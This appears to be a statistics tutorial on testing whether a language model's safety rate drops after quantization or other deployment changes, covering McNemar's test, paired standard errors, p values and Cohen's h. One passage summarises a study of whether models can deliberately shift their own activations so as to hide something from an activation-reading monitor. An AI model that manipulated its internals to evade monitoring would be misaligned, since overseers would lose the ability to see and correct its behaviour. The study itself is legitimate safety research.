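# Effect sizes and significance tests for comparing model safety across deployment settings

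## Comparing the safety of one model in two settings

A safety test of a language model usually consists of a fixed list of requests, many of them harmful, and a rule for deciding whether each response is safe. Evaluators score the responses and publish a percentage, which describes the model as they ran it. Other people then compress the model to fit cheaper hardware, fine-tune it on their own data, place it inside a program that gives it tools, or switch off the reasoning it writes before it answers. To find out whether the model is still as safe after such a change, someone has to run the test again and compare the two percentages. The percentages nearly always differ a little by chance, and even a real difference may be too small to matter.

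An item is one question or request in the test. The safety rate is the share of items on which the model's response counts as safe. The deployment setting, or setting, is everything about how an operator runs a model apart from the item itself: the numerical precision of its weights, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, placed before the user's message), the scaffold (a program around the model that splits up tasks or calls tools), the reasoning mode and the company that serves it. A variant is a changed version of the model itself. The most common kind comes from quantization, which means storing the weights at lower precision so that the model needs fewer computing resources to run. The drop is the safety rate in the reference setting minus the rate in the new one, in percentage points, so a negative drop means that the safety rate was higher in the new setting.

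### The tested model and the served model

The model that evaluators tested often differs from the one that answers users, and outsiders can rarely check. A 2026 audit, *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, examined the public documentation of seven model developers and six hosting companies, which serve models on their own machines. It checked whether a user could trace a published safety evaluation to the system now being served, a link it calls the chain of custody. The full criterion required a version label on the evaluated model, a version label that users can see when they query the served model through its programming interface (API), and a clear account of when a change in behaviour triggers a new evaluation or narrows the claims of an old one. None of the 13 providers met it.

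The same researchers also ran four small probes directly on served systems. One examined responses that steer a user towards safety without refusing, and another compared endpoints (the addresses at which a provider answers queries) for a single model, DeepSeek V3. The other two compared languages within one deployment and repeated queries over 30 days under deterministic conditions. Behaviour could vary in all four respects. The probes illustrate the problem but give no estimate of how common it is. The researchers could not say what caused the variation, because no public information links the served system to a particular tested model.

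Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, found much the same in a separate sample of nine developers and seven hosts. Seven of the nine developers publish numerical safety results, but none of them gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model behind the API is the one in those results. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5, for instance, reports scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not match these names to the dated versions offered through the API. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI states the numerical precision at which it serves each model. One person did the scoring and a co-author checked the evidence. Abraham and Bucknall note that a low score reflects missing disclosure and is not evidence of misconduct.

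A model's name can stay the same when its weights change or when the components around them change, such as prompts, safety filters and routing rules. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API lacks, so the same GPT-5 weights can behave differently in the two places. A provider might also swap in a smaller or quantized model without telling anyone. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, a 2025 study, reports that methods relying on software alone detect such swaps unreliably. In a forum post, *The name is not the model*, one tester describes sending the same harmful requests to one model name by two routes and getting very different rates of compliance, though the test covered only one model and used a specially built prompt.

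None of this proves that published scores are wrong. *IBIB* (2026), which sets out a protocol for testing AI systems by the route that serves them, reports no documented case in which a benchmark blamed a model for a limit of the serving route. It adds that proving such a case would take records that public leaderboards do not keep. But *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, names bugs and instabilities at API providers as the largest source of evaluation errors. Such faults could raise or lower a safety score. For example, an empty or cut-off reply to a harmful request may well count as safe.

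Evaluators should measure safety in the setting that people will use. Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, argues that an evaluation holds only for the artifact tested, so evaluators should record its precision and configuration. Labels alone may not be enough, because in the cases he examined the nominal precision understated the real amount of compression by a factor of three to 14. Even tests of the right artifact leave some uncertainty. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, hold that most evaluations before release give limited evidence about behaviour afterwards, and a list of test requests can at best approximate what users will type.

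Whether an evaluator can explain a difference also depends on who controls the settings. Someone who downloads a model's weights and runs them at two precisions, with everything else fixed, can attribute a systematic difference to the precision, as in Ferrara's own experiments. Someone who queries two hosted services can measure a difference just as well, using the same statistics, but usually cannot tell what caused it.

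### An invented example

Suppose a company runs a model at full precision and is thinking of replacing it with a quantized variant. It sends the same 500 harmful requests to both and counts a refusal as the safe response. Both models refuse 445 requests. The original alone refuses 25, the variant alone refuses 10, and neither refuses the remaining 20.

| | Variant refuses | Variant complies | Total |
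|---|---|---|---|
| Original refuses | 445 | 25 | 470 |
| Original complies | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 455 | 45 | 500 |

The safety rate is 94% (470 out of 500) for the original and 91% (455 out of 500) for the variant, a drop of 3 percentage points.

This is a paired comparison because the company tests the same 500 requests in both settings and compares the results item by item. The model behaves alike in both settings on 465 requests. The other 35 are discordant items, safe in one setting and unsafe in the other. The variant lost 25 refusals and gained 10, and the net loss of 15 out of 500 accounts for the whole drop of 3 percentage points. The safety rates would also be 94% and 91% if the variant had lost 15 refusals and gained none, or if it had lost 45 and gained 30. The first case would be a small, consistent decline, while in the second, behavior would have changed on 75 requests,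 with most of the changes cancelling out. Readers can't distinguish these cases from the two published rates, which is a good reason to keep the results for each item.

The comparison also depends on scoring both columns the same way. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators always to use the same scoring criteria and graders across the versions they compare. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. It is mainly about capability tests and does not cover refusal testing, but the same principle applies. If the grader for one column counted a polite change of subject as safe and the grader for the other did not, the company could find a drop in safety between two identical models.

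### Noise, intervals and tests

The original model would probably not have refused exactly 470 of a different 500 requests of the same kind. This variation from one set of requests to the next is called sampling noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to the statistics of model evaluations, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. The evaluator wants to know the score over that whole population, and the observed score is an estimate of it. Randomness in the model's answers adds some further noise.

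The score on these 500 requests can be read as an estimate of how the model handles similar requests or, since nobody draws test items at random, as a fact about these 500 alone. Both readings are legitimate. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar ones. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because they also depend on which questions happened to be in the test, so two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy usually matters more for safety because users will send requests that are not on the company's list.

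The standard error measures the typical size of the noise, that is, how far an observed rate tends to fall from the true one. When each item scores either safe or unsafe, the formula is

standard error = √( p × (1 − p) / n ),

where p is the observed safety rate and n the number of items. For the original model this is √(0.94 × 0.06 / 500), or about 1.1 points. For the variant it is about 1.3 points. Because n sits under a square root, precision is expensive: halving the standard error takes four times as many items. A test with 50 requests instead of 500 would have a standard error of about 3.4 points at a 94% safety rate, which is more than the entire drop in the example.

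A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. The usual 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the observed rate to 1.96 above it, which gives 91.9% to 96.1% for the original and 88.5% to 93.5% for the variant. The 95% describes the method: if many evaluators repeated the study with fresh items and each computed an interval in this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. (It does not mean that this particular interval has a 95% chance of being right, although people often read it so.)

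The overlap between the two intervals does not show that the difference could just be luck. Each interval describes one rate on its own, while the company wants to know about the difference between them. The two models also answered the same requests. If the list happened to contain unusually easy requests, both rates went up together, and subtracting one rate from the other largely cancels this effect. Miller therefore recommends computing the standard error from the differences on each item whenever both models have answered the same questions. He calls the gain in precision "free" because it requires no extra data.

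A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, here that the two settings have the same true safety rate. The p value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if that hypothesis were true. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. The p value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and it does not measure the size of the difference.

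Tests can also miss true differences. Power is the probability that a test detects a true difference of a given size, and researchers commonly plan for 80%. It rises with the number of items and the size of the difference. In a study with low power, "no significant drop" provides almost no information, because the test would probably have given that result even if the model had become less safe. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore tells evaluators to consider power when they choose a benchmark, before they have any results.

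Effect size is how large a difference is, not how sure one can be that it exists. The simplest effect size is the drop in percentage points, and others rescale it so that people can compare results across studies. Miller's invented comparison of two models shows that a larger difference can be less certain. On a mathematics test of 5,000 questions, the models differ by 2.5 points, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 3.8, so the difference is significant. On a coding test of 164 questions, they differ by 3.1 points, but the interval runs from 7.2 points in one direction to 1.0 in the other. This interval includes zero, so the difference is not significant.

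### Three questions about one drop

The company with the quantized variant wants to know whether there is a drop in safety, how large it is, and whether it matters. Papers and product announcements often answer only one of these questions and leave the reader to assume the other answers. For example, they may describe a model as "significantly less safe" after a drop of half a point in a very large test, or report "no significant difference" after a drop of ten points in a small one.

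The significance test assesses whether there is a drop at all, and the evidence in the example is the 25 to 10 split among the discordant items. The drop in the table is 3 points, but this is an estimate with an interval around it. In relative terms, the variant complies with 50% more harmful requests than the original (45 compared with 30). Both descriptions are accurate, but the 3-point figure makes the change seem smaller.

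No formula can determine whether the drop matters. If the service received a million harmful requests a month and the rates from the test carried over, 3 points would mean 30,000 more harmful responses. That could be tolerable if the extra responses were mildly rude jokes but not if they were working instructions for a weapon, and the safety rate doesn't distinguish between them. The company can set a margin, the largest drop it would accept as unimportant, and then check whether the data rule out a larger one. It has to set the margin before it sees the results, because afterwards it would be tempted to choose one that the variant passes.

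## What a significance test says about a drop in safety

The textbook test for two percentages assumes two separate samples, as if the company had sent one list of 500 requests to the original model and a different list to the variant. Under that assumption the standard error of the drop combines the errors of both rates:

√( 0.94 × 0.06 / 500 + 0.91 × 0.09 / 500 ) = 1.66 percentage points.

Dividing the 3-point drop by its standard error of 1.66 points gives a z score of 1.80, meaning that the observed drop is 1.80 standard errors from zero. If the two true rates were equal, chance would produce a z score at least this far from zero, in either direction, about 7% of the time, so p = 0.07. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −0.3 to 6.3 points. By the usual convention, the company would report no significant drop.

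This calculation ignores that both models answered the same requests. Sometimes it is the only option. Miller notes that an analyst who has only two published scores and their standard errors can still compare them this way, even if the two tests used different subsets of the questions. But the company has the results for every request, and it reaches a different conclusion when it uses them.

### McNemar's test

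In 1947 the statistician Quinn McNemar described a test for comparing two percentages from the same items. It uses only the discordant items, those on which the two results differ. The 465 requests on which the two models agree add the same number of refusals to both totals, so they don't affect the difference between them. *RefusalBench* (2026) uses the test to compare versions of Anthropic's Opus model on biological research prompts, and gives the same reason, that prompts both versions refuse or both answer carry no information about whether the refusal policy has changed.

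That leaves 35 requests. If the variant were as safe as the original, a discordant request would be as likely to be a gained refusal as a lost one, like the toss of a fair coin. The company can therefore ask how often 35 fair tosses split 25 to 10 or more unevenly. The answer comes from counting outcomes:

p = 2 × [ C(35,0) + C(35,1) + … + C(35,10) ] / 2³⁵ = 0.017,

where C(35,k) is the number of ways to pick k requests out of 35. The factor of 2 covers equally uneven splits in the other direction. This is the exact form of the test. With the same data and the same two safety rates, the p value has fallen from 0.07 to 0.017, and the drop is now significant.

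McNemar's original version approximates the coin-toss calculation with a simple formula. If b is the number of refusals lost and c the number gained, the statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c). Here that is 225 / 35 = 6.43, which gives p = 0.011. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared several versions across 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. At a 5% threshold, the exact test's false-alarm rate never rose above 3.7%, and it missed more real differences as a result. The original formula's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but never went beyond 5.4%. The paper recommends a compromise, the mid-p test, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p value. Its false-alarm rate never exceeded 5% in these scenarios, and it had nearly as much power as the original formula.

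The choice hardly matters for the company, since the mid-p value is also 0.011, but it matters near the threshold. In one of the medical studies that Fagerland and colleagues reanalysed, the exact test gave p = 0.053 and the mid-p test gave 0.035. They advise against ever reporting the exact test or a version with a continuity correction, but researchers who study language models still use both. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (2026), for example, uses the correction.

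### The paired standard error

McNemar's test gives a p value but no range for the drop. To get a range, the company can score each request +1 if the variant lost a refusal, −1 if it gained one and 0 if nothing changed. The average of these scores is (25 − 10) / 500 = 0.03, which is the drop.

The variance of the scores is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. Every discordant request has a squared score of 1 and every other request has 0, so the average square is 35 / 500 = 0.07. Subtracting 0.03² = 0.0009 leaves 0.0691. In general, for n items,

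paired standard error = √( [ (b + c) / n − ((b − c) / n)² ] / n ),

and here it is √(0.0691 / 500), or 1.18 percentage points. The 95% interval is 3 ± 1.96 × 1.18, which runs from 0.7 to 5.3 points.

Miller's 2024 guide brought this practice to language model evaluations. It explains that pairing reduces the variance of the estimated drop by twice the covariance of the two sets of scores, divided by n. The covariance is positive when the models tend to fail on the same items. In the example, there were 20 requests out of 500 that both models complied with. If their failures had been unrelated, there would have been about three.

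The correlation between the two columns of results is about 0.51, so pairing halves the variance of the estimated difference. Without pairing, the company would have needed about 1,000 requests per model for the same precision. Miller works an example with a correlation of 0.5 and reports a reduction of one third, but his formula gives one half. He asks evaluators to publish the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation. Outsiders can use the correlation to calculate the paired standard error from the two separate ones.

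Pairing doesn't always make a difference look more certain. The rates would also be 94% and 91% if the variant had lost 15 refusals and gained none, or lost 45 and gained 30. The p-value is about 0.00006 in the first case and about 0.11 in the second. In the second case, the paired standard error is 1.73 points, slightly larger than the unpaired one, because the two models never fail on the same request.

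### Detecting a drop of less than one point

*When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) applies McNemar's test to the accuracy, not the safety, of models modified to run faster or more cheaply. The paper uses an exact, one-sided version, which tests only for a decline. The test is based on the share of discordant items on which the original model did better, b / (b + c). The modified model is worse if and only if the true share is above one half. For the company's variant, the observed share is 25 / 35, or 71%, and the one-sided p value is 0.008, half the two-sided one. An evaluator may use the one-sided value only if they decided to test for a decline before seeing the results.

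Their most instructive case is Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, tested on 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. One modification used 8-bit precision for both the attention calculations and the key-value cache, which is the model's running record of the text it has already processed. Accuracy fell by 0.79 points. The modified model got 1,241 questions wrong that the original had answered correctly and 1,042 right that the original had missed, so the paired test gave a p value of about 0.00002. Treating the two scores as independent samples would have given a z score of about 1.79, almost the same as in the company's unpaired calculation, and a one-sided p value of about 0.04. The same modification lowered the accuracy of the larger Llama-3.3 70B by 0.29 points, which was also statistically significant (p = 0.025).

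Kübler and colleagues also made four changes that in theory should not affect the answers: they repeated the same run, used different serving software, used one processor instead of eight, and switched to another type of processor. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the answers still changed from right to wrong or the reverse, because tiny rounding errors can change a model's answer. On one benchmark of 541 questions, the new serving software alone lowered the score by 0.9 points. A fixed rule such as "investigate any drop above half a point" would have raised a false alarm there, whereas McNemar's test flagged none of the four changes.

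It also separated two variants that could not be told apart by the number of changed results alone. The variant with the 8-bit cache changed on 9.0% of the items and had become worse. Another 8-bit variant changed on 8.7%, but its gains and losses nearly balanced (1,095 lost, 1,106 gained).

Kübler and colleagues offer three methods for combining results from several benchmarks. The pooled test adds up all the losses and all the gains and treats them as results from one large benchmark. The max drop test picks the benchmark with the largest decline relative to its own noise, then uses simulation to check how often chance would produce a largest decline of that size. Fisher's method computes a p value for each benchmark and merges them, so several results that are weak evidence individually can be strong evidence together. In simulations with up to 20 tasks, the pooled test was best at detecting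 a small decline spread over all tasks, the max drop test was best at detecting a decline in a single task, and Fisher's method ranked between them.

The choice of method can determine whether a drop counts as significant. One variant with 8-bit weights lost only 0.11 points overall, which was not significant in the pooled test (p = 0.21). The other two methods gave p values of about 0.01, largely because of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions on which the variant lost 17 correct answers and gained four. Kübler and colleagues flag a model if any of the three methods gives a p value below 5%. This could in principle raise the false alarm rate to 15%, although it stayed lower in their simulations.

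### From accuracy to safety

The same mathematics applies to safety as to accuracy. McNemar's test needs only a yes-or-no score for each item and the same items in both settings, so "yes" can mean a refusal just as well as a correct answer. The methods for combining tasks also apply, with categories of harm in place of benchmarks. The max drop test may be especially useful because a variant might become less safe only on, say, requests about self-harm, and a pooled test could miss this among hundreds of unrelated requests.

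This sensitivity does not carry over to safety tests, which are usually much smaller. In a list of 500 requests, a drop of 0.79 points is about four requests. Even if the variant lost four refusals and gained none, the one-sided p value would be 1/16, or 0.06. A drop of less than one point therefore cannot be significant in a test of this size. Pairing also tends to help less when nearly every response is safe. Kübler and colleagues estimate that pairing cuts the variance to about a fifth for a typical optimized model with accuracy near 50%, but in the company's example it only halves the variance.

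*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) used the exact test to compare refusals by 16-bit and 4-bit versions of eight small models, each with fewer than two billion parameters, on 520 harmful instructions. Refusals fell significantly in four models and rose significantly in none. A larger drop did not always come with stronger evidence. After quantization, the refusal rate fell by 4.0 percentage points for SmolLM2-135M and 6.2 points for Gemma-3-1B. The published percentages imply that SmolLM2-135M stopped refusing 22 instructions and started refusing one, while Gemma-3-1B stopped refusing 62 and started refusing 30. The p value is about 0.000006 for SmolLM2-135M and 0.001 for Gemma-3-1B.

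Their main concern is scoring, where accuracy and safety tests differ most. A multiple-choice question has an answer key, but someone has to decide whether a response counts as a refusal, and automatic methods make mistakes. If a method makes the same mistakes at both precisions, it can shrink a real drop but can't create one. If quantization changes how a model phrases its refusals, and the method misses the new phrasing, a drop can appear where there is none. After checking against human labels, Abbas and colleagues estimated that 4-bit quantization raised harmful compliance by 2.6 to 3.0 points on average, whereas their improved keyword detector showed a 4.7-point fall in refusals. A significance test can't correct this kind of error because its calculation treats every score as correct.

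### Sample size and the p value

Suppose the company had run a shorter or longer test and again found a 3-point drop, with 7% of the requests discordant.

| Requests | Refusals lost | Refusals gained | Drop | 95% interval | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 2 | 3 points | −2.2 to 8.2 | 0.45 |
| 500 | 25 | 10 | 3 points | 0.7 to 5.3 | 0.017 |
| 5,000 | 250 | 100 | 3 points | 2.3 to 3.7 | about 10⁻¹⁵ |

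The estimated drop is the same in every row. The p value falls from unremarkable to extremely small only because the company asked more questions. *Safety Game* (2025), which presents a method for making a model's answers safer without retraining it, acknowledges that its selection procedure involves no randomness, so significance depends on the number of items. It uses a benchmark with 11,435 items.

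A statistically significant result can also accompany a trivial drop in safety. McNemar's test ignores the items on which the models agree, so 25 losses and 10 gains give p = 0.017 whether the list contained 500 requests or 50,000. The drop would be 3 percentage points in the shorter list and 0.03 in the longer one. Readers therefore need the rates or the interval, not only the p value, to know how large the drop is.

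### What a p value leaves open

In 2016 the American Statistical Association took the unusual step of issuing a statement on how to use p values, *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016). More than two dozen experts with differing views helped prepare it. Most of its six principles correct misreadings of p values that also appear in reports on model safety.

The chance that a drop in safety is real depends partly on how common real drops are. So p = 0.017 does not mean that there is a 1.7% chance that the drop is a fluke and a 98.3% chance that it is real. That is the most common misreading, and the statement rejects it. Suppose a company tests 100 variants, of which 10 are less safe than the original and 90 are equally safe. A one-sided test with 80% power and a 5% threshold would catch about eight of the 10 and raise false alarms about four or five of the 90, so more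 than a third of the significant results would be wrong. If 50 of the 100 variants were less safe, only about 6% of the significant results would be wrong.

The statement also warns against reading a p value as a measure of an effect's size or importance. In the 5,000-request row above, p = 10⁻¹⁵ makes it nearly certain that something changed, but the company would still have to decide whether 3 points is acceptable.

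The most dangerous misreading in safety work is to treat a high p value as evidence that nothing changed. With 100 requests the company gets p = 0.45, but the best estimate is still a drop of 3 points and the interval includes a drop of 8, so the result does not show that quantization left safety unaffected. Wasserstein and Lazar point out that many other hypotheses may fit the data as well as the null hypothesis or better. *Power-of-Two Leaky Integrate-and-Fire Neurons for Event-Driven Vision-Language-Action Inference* (2026), a robotics paper, found no significant difference between its main designs and the original in 2,000 paired trials each, and added that this does not establish equivalence. Supporting a claim of equivalence requires an equivalence test, which starts from a declared margin.

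### Whether to keep significance tests

Some statisticians want to do more than correct misreadings. According to the American Statistical Association's *Editorial Calls Time on ‘Statistically Significant’ in Research* (2021), Wasserstein, Lazar and Allen Schirm concluded in a 2019 editorial for a special issue of 43 papers on the subject that researchers should stop using the term "statistically significant" and report p values as continuous quantities.

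The company's data illustrate the case against the threshold. An analyst who forgets to pair the results gets a p value of 0.07 and reports no significant drop, while one who pairs them gets 0.017 and reports a significant drop for the same variant. A label that changes so easily is a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model. People are also tempted to try several analyses and keep the one they like, which the 2016 statement says makes the resulting p values essentially uninterpretable. And a quantized model is a different model, so its true safety rate is probably never exactly the same as the original's. On this view, a test of "no difference" tests a hypothesis that is already presumed false.

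Others think that abolition would do more harm than good. The association's president set up a task force in 2019 because of concerns that readers might take the editorial for official policy. In the task force's statement, *The ASA President's Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability*, Benjamini, De Veaux and colleagues (2021) defended p values and significance tests, properly applied and interpreted, as "important tools that should not be abandoned". They also argued that thresholds are helpful when someone has to act. Lakens (2024), in *How were we supposed to move beyond p < .05*, read all 43 papers and saw no noticeable change in practice five years later.

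For model safety, the defenders have the stronger argument, at least for a first check. The company must decide whether to replace the model, and it needs a rule to separate ordinary noise from a reason to investigate. The unchanged models in the study by Kübler and colleagues show how often scores move for no important reason. The same study weakens the objection that a large enough test flags everything, because even with more than 25,000 questions, the pooled test did not flag most of the 8-bit variants of the smaller Llama model. Their true accuracy may have changed slightly, but not by enough for the test to detect.

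The threshold is a choice. Kübler and colleagues use 5% but attach no special meaning to it, and a safety team might reasonably prefer 10% for a first check, because missing a real drop can do more harm than running a second test. A team can also require a minimum difference. *Maya a1* (2026), which studies how the order of answer options affects a decision model, required p below 0.01 and a difference of at least 5 points, and fixed both numbers before computing the results they applied to. The company's drop would fail both conditions. With 5,000 requests it would meet the first but not the second, so a team that used this rule for safety would have to accept ignoring a near-certain 3-point drop.

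Whichever rule the company picks, it can report its results in enough detail for readers to apply their own: "The variant lost 25 refusals and gained 10 out of 500, a drop of 3 points (95% interval 0.7 to 5.3, exact McNemar p = 0.017)." Readers who distrust thresholds can ignore the p value, and those who prefer the mid-p test can compute it from the counts.

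## How large a drop is, and what medium and large mean

The company has good reason to think that its quantized variant is less safe than the original. Whether the drop is large depends heavily on the measure. A drop of 3 points here means 50% more harmful responses, but on a scale that many researchers use, the effect is too slight to count even as "small".

### Differences, ratios and odds

Statisticians call the drop a risk difference. Medical researchers often invert it to get the number needed to harm, which here is 1 / 0.03, or about 33. For every 33 harmful requests that go to the variant instead of the original, the company should expect one extra harmful response.

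This number is easy to picture but hard to interpret when the drop is uncertain. The interval for the drop, 0.7 to 5.3 points, becomes 19 to about 140 requests. In the shorter test with 100 requests, the interval ran from −2.2 to 8.2 points, so the variant might cause one extra harmful response in every 12 requests or prevent one in every 45. That interval also includes a drop of zero, which converts to an infinite number of requests. It's better to report the interval for the drop itself and convert only the estimate.

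The risk ratio divides one unsafe rate by the other. For the company it is 45 / 30, or 1.5. Its uncertainty is easiest to calculate on a logarithmic scale, where for paired data

standard error of log ratio = √( (b + c) / (u₀ × u₁) ).

Here b and c are again the refusals lost and gained, and u₀ and u₁ are the two counts of unsafe responses. This gives √(35 / (30 × 45)) = 0.16 and a 95% interval from about 1.09 to 2.06. The variant may produce anywhere from about 9% more unsafe responses than the original to about twice as many.

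An analyst could also divide the safety rates, which gives 0.91 / 0.94 = 0.97. This ratio is almost useless when nearly all responses are safe, because it stays close to 1 even if the rate of harmful responses rises severalfold. If a model went from 99.9% to 99% safe, its rate of harmful responses would rise tenfold, but the ratio of safety rates would only fall to 0.99.

The odds ratio compares odds instead of rates. The odds of an unsafe response are the number of unsafe responses divided by the number of safe ones, so the odds ratio here is (45 / 455) / (30 / 470) = 1.55. Analysts often report it because logistic regression, a standard method for modelling yes-or-no outcomes, produces odds ratios. The odds ratio is close to the risk ratio when unsafe responses are rare, as they are here, but the two can differ widely when unsafe responses are common. For example, a rise from 50% unsafe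 to 75% has a risk ratio of 1.5 and an odds ratio of 3. People tend to read odds ratios as risk ratios, and in this example they would think the unsafe rate had tripled when it had risen to 1.5 times its earlier value.

Paired data have a second odds ratio, b / c, which is 25 / 10 = 2.5 for the company. It estimates how much the odds of an unsafe response rise for a given request, whereas the overall odds ratio of 1.55 compares the totals over the whole list. The list mixes easy and hard requests, which pulls the overall ratio towards 1. Both ratios are valid, but if a report says only "the odds ratio was 2.5", readers can't tell which one it is.

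A ratio alone doesn't give the expected number of harmful responses. The ratio is 1.5 whether harmful responses rise from 30 to 45 in 500 requests or from two to three in a million.

### Cohen's h

Jacob Cohen, an American psychologist, proposed an effect size for two proportions that now often appears in studies of language models. For safety rates p₀ in the reference setting and p₁ in the new one, it is

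h = 2 arcsin(√p₀) − 2 arcsin(√p₁),

with the angles in radians. For the company, 2 arcsin(√0.94) is 2.65 and 2 arcsin(√0.91) is 2.53, and h comes to 0.11. The largest possible value, for a fall from 100% to 0%, is π, or about 3.14.

The effect size h uses the arcsine transformation because the standard error of a rate depends on the rate itself. With 500 requests, the standard error is 2.2 points at a safety rate of 50% but only 0.14 points at 99.9%, so a 3-point drop is much easier to detect from the higher starting rate. The arcsine function stretches the scale near 0% and 100% so that the standard error is roughly 1/√n at any rate, where n is the number of requests. Two differences with the same h are then about equally easy to detect with the same number of requests.

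For independent samples of n₀ and n₁ items,

standard error of h ≈ √( 1/n₀ + 1/n₁ ).

With 500 requests in each setting this is 0.063, so the 95% interval runs from −0.01 to 0.24 and includes zero, just like the unpaired interval for the drop. If the two settings answered the same requests, an analyst can multiply the standard error by √(1 − r), where r is the correlation between the two columns of results. The company's correlation of 0.51 brings it down to 0.044 and gives an interval from 0.03 to 0.20. (The approximation is poor when one setting has very few unsafe responses, and worst when it has none.)

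Researchers can easily run a paired test but forget to compute a paired effect size. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) studied whether language models can deliberately change their own internal activations, which might let them hide something from a monitor that reads those activations. Four models repeated a fixed sentence for 50 turns, and after each turn they received a score computed from their activations. In some sessions the score rewarded a shift in one direction (towards "positive", say), and in others it rewarded a shift in the opposite direction. The researchers then compared how often the models themselves classified the sentence as positive between the two kinds of session.

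They used McNemar's exact test because the same sentences appeared in both conditions, but they calculated the interval for h with the formula for independent samples. With 256 sentences per condition, that formula gives a margin of ±0.17, so an h of 0.15 could be significant in the test even though its published interval includes zero.

### Where the labels come from

In his textbook *Statistical Power Analysis for the Behavioral Sciences* (2nd ed., 1988), Cohen called an h of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. He used the same three numbers for d, his effect size for differences between averages. He wanted to help psychologists plan studies, because researchers have to assume an effect size to work out how many people to recruit, and many had no idea what size to assume.

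Cohen chose the numbers by judgement. A medium effect was one a careful observer could notice without measuring anything, a small one was clearly weaker without being trivial, and a large one was about as far above medium as small was below it. For d, his example of a small effect was the difference in height between 15- and 16-year-old girls, and his example of a medium effect was the difference between 14- and 18-year-olds. In a 1962 survey of published psychology, he had instead used 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 for small, medium and large.

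He also warned that what counts as a small or large effect depends on the field and the method of measurement, and that fixed definitions for such different kinds of research risk being misused. He recommended the labels only when a researcher has no better basis for judging the size of an effect. An evaluator who has measured two safety rates can use those rates as a better basis.

Converting the labels back into safety rates makes clear what they imply.

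| Safety rate before | After a "small" drop (h = 0.2) | After a "medium" drop (h = 0.5) | After a "large" drop (h = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 82.5% |
| 99% | 96.0% | 88.2% | 77.0% |
| 95% | 89.8% | 79.0% | 65.7% |
| 80% | 71.5% | 57.2% | 42.2% |
| 50% | 40.1% | 26.0% | 14.1% |

For a model that starts at 95%, a small drop doubles the rate of harmful responses, from 5% to about 10%. A medium drop quadruples it, to about 20%, and after a large drop the model complies with about a third of harmful requests. Few safety teams would wait for a "large" effect before worrying. The company's own variant would have to fall from 94% to about 88% before the drop counted as even a small one, and its rate of harmful responses would nearly double by then.

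The labels "medium" and "large" suit the kind of data Cohen had in mind. Psychologists often compare groups whose scores overlap heavily, so it makes sense to judge a difference against the ordinary variation among people. But a safety team counts harmful events, and the damage from one event doesn't depend on how much the other responses vary.

### Hard cases for the labels

The same drop can fall on either side of a label, depending on where it starts.

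| Safety rate | Drop | Ratio of unsafe rates | Number needed to harm | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 47% | 3 points | 1.06 | 33 | 0.06 |
| 94% to 91% | 3 points | 1.5 | 33 | 0.11 |
| 99.9% to 96.9% | 3 points | 31 | 33 | 0.29 |
| 99.9% to 99.0% | 0.9 points | 10 | 111 | 0.14 |
| 50% to 40% | 10 points | 1.2 | 10 | 0.20 |

The first three models each produce 30 more harmful responses per 1,000 harmful requests, so their users are exposed to the same added harm, but only the third model's drop reaches the threshold for "small". One could defend this because a model that was almost perfectly safe has changed its character in a way that a model at 50% has not. By that reasoning, the tenfold rise in harmful responses in the fourth row should also alarm people, yet its h is only 0.14, which is below the threshold for "small" and not much larger than the company's 0.11.

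These results follow from the formula. When unsafe responses are rare, h is approximately 2 × (√u₁ − √u₀), where u₀ and u₁ are now the unsafe rates. Because it compares square roots, h is somewhere between a difference and a ratio of the rates. Taking square roots makes the noise uniform across rates, but nobody has argued that the harm from a model grows with the square root of its unsafe rate.

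Published results contain the same puzzles. *DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) measured how often four leading models refuse to produce misleading rhetoric. Each prompt gave a claim, such as "The Earth is flat", and asked the model to deflect it with a fallacy: changing the subject, attacking the speaker or pointing to someone else's wrongdoing. There were 80 claims and 15 prompt templates, and each model answered every combination five times. Two other language models scored the responses. Some templates asked directly, some began by mentioning a political campaign, some stated an intent to manipulate an opponent, and some asked the model to act as a debate coach helping students recognize such tactics. The templates vary the request, not the deployment setting, but the arithmetic is the same. Kanke labels h as large from 0.8 up and leaves values below 0.2 unlabelled.

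| Model and change of framing | Refusal rate | Change | h | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, direct to political | 32.8% to 100.0% | +67.2 points | 1.92 | large |
| GPT-5.5, direct to coach | 32.8% to 0.0% | −32.8 points | 1.22 | large |
| Claude Opus 4.7, direct to political | 37.6% to 85.2% | +47.6 points | 1.03 | large |
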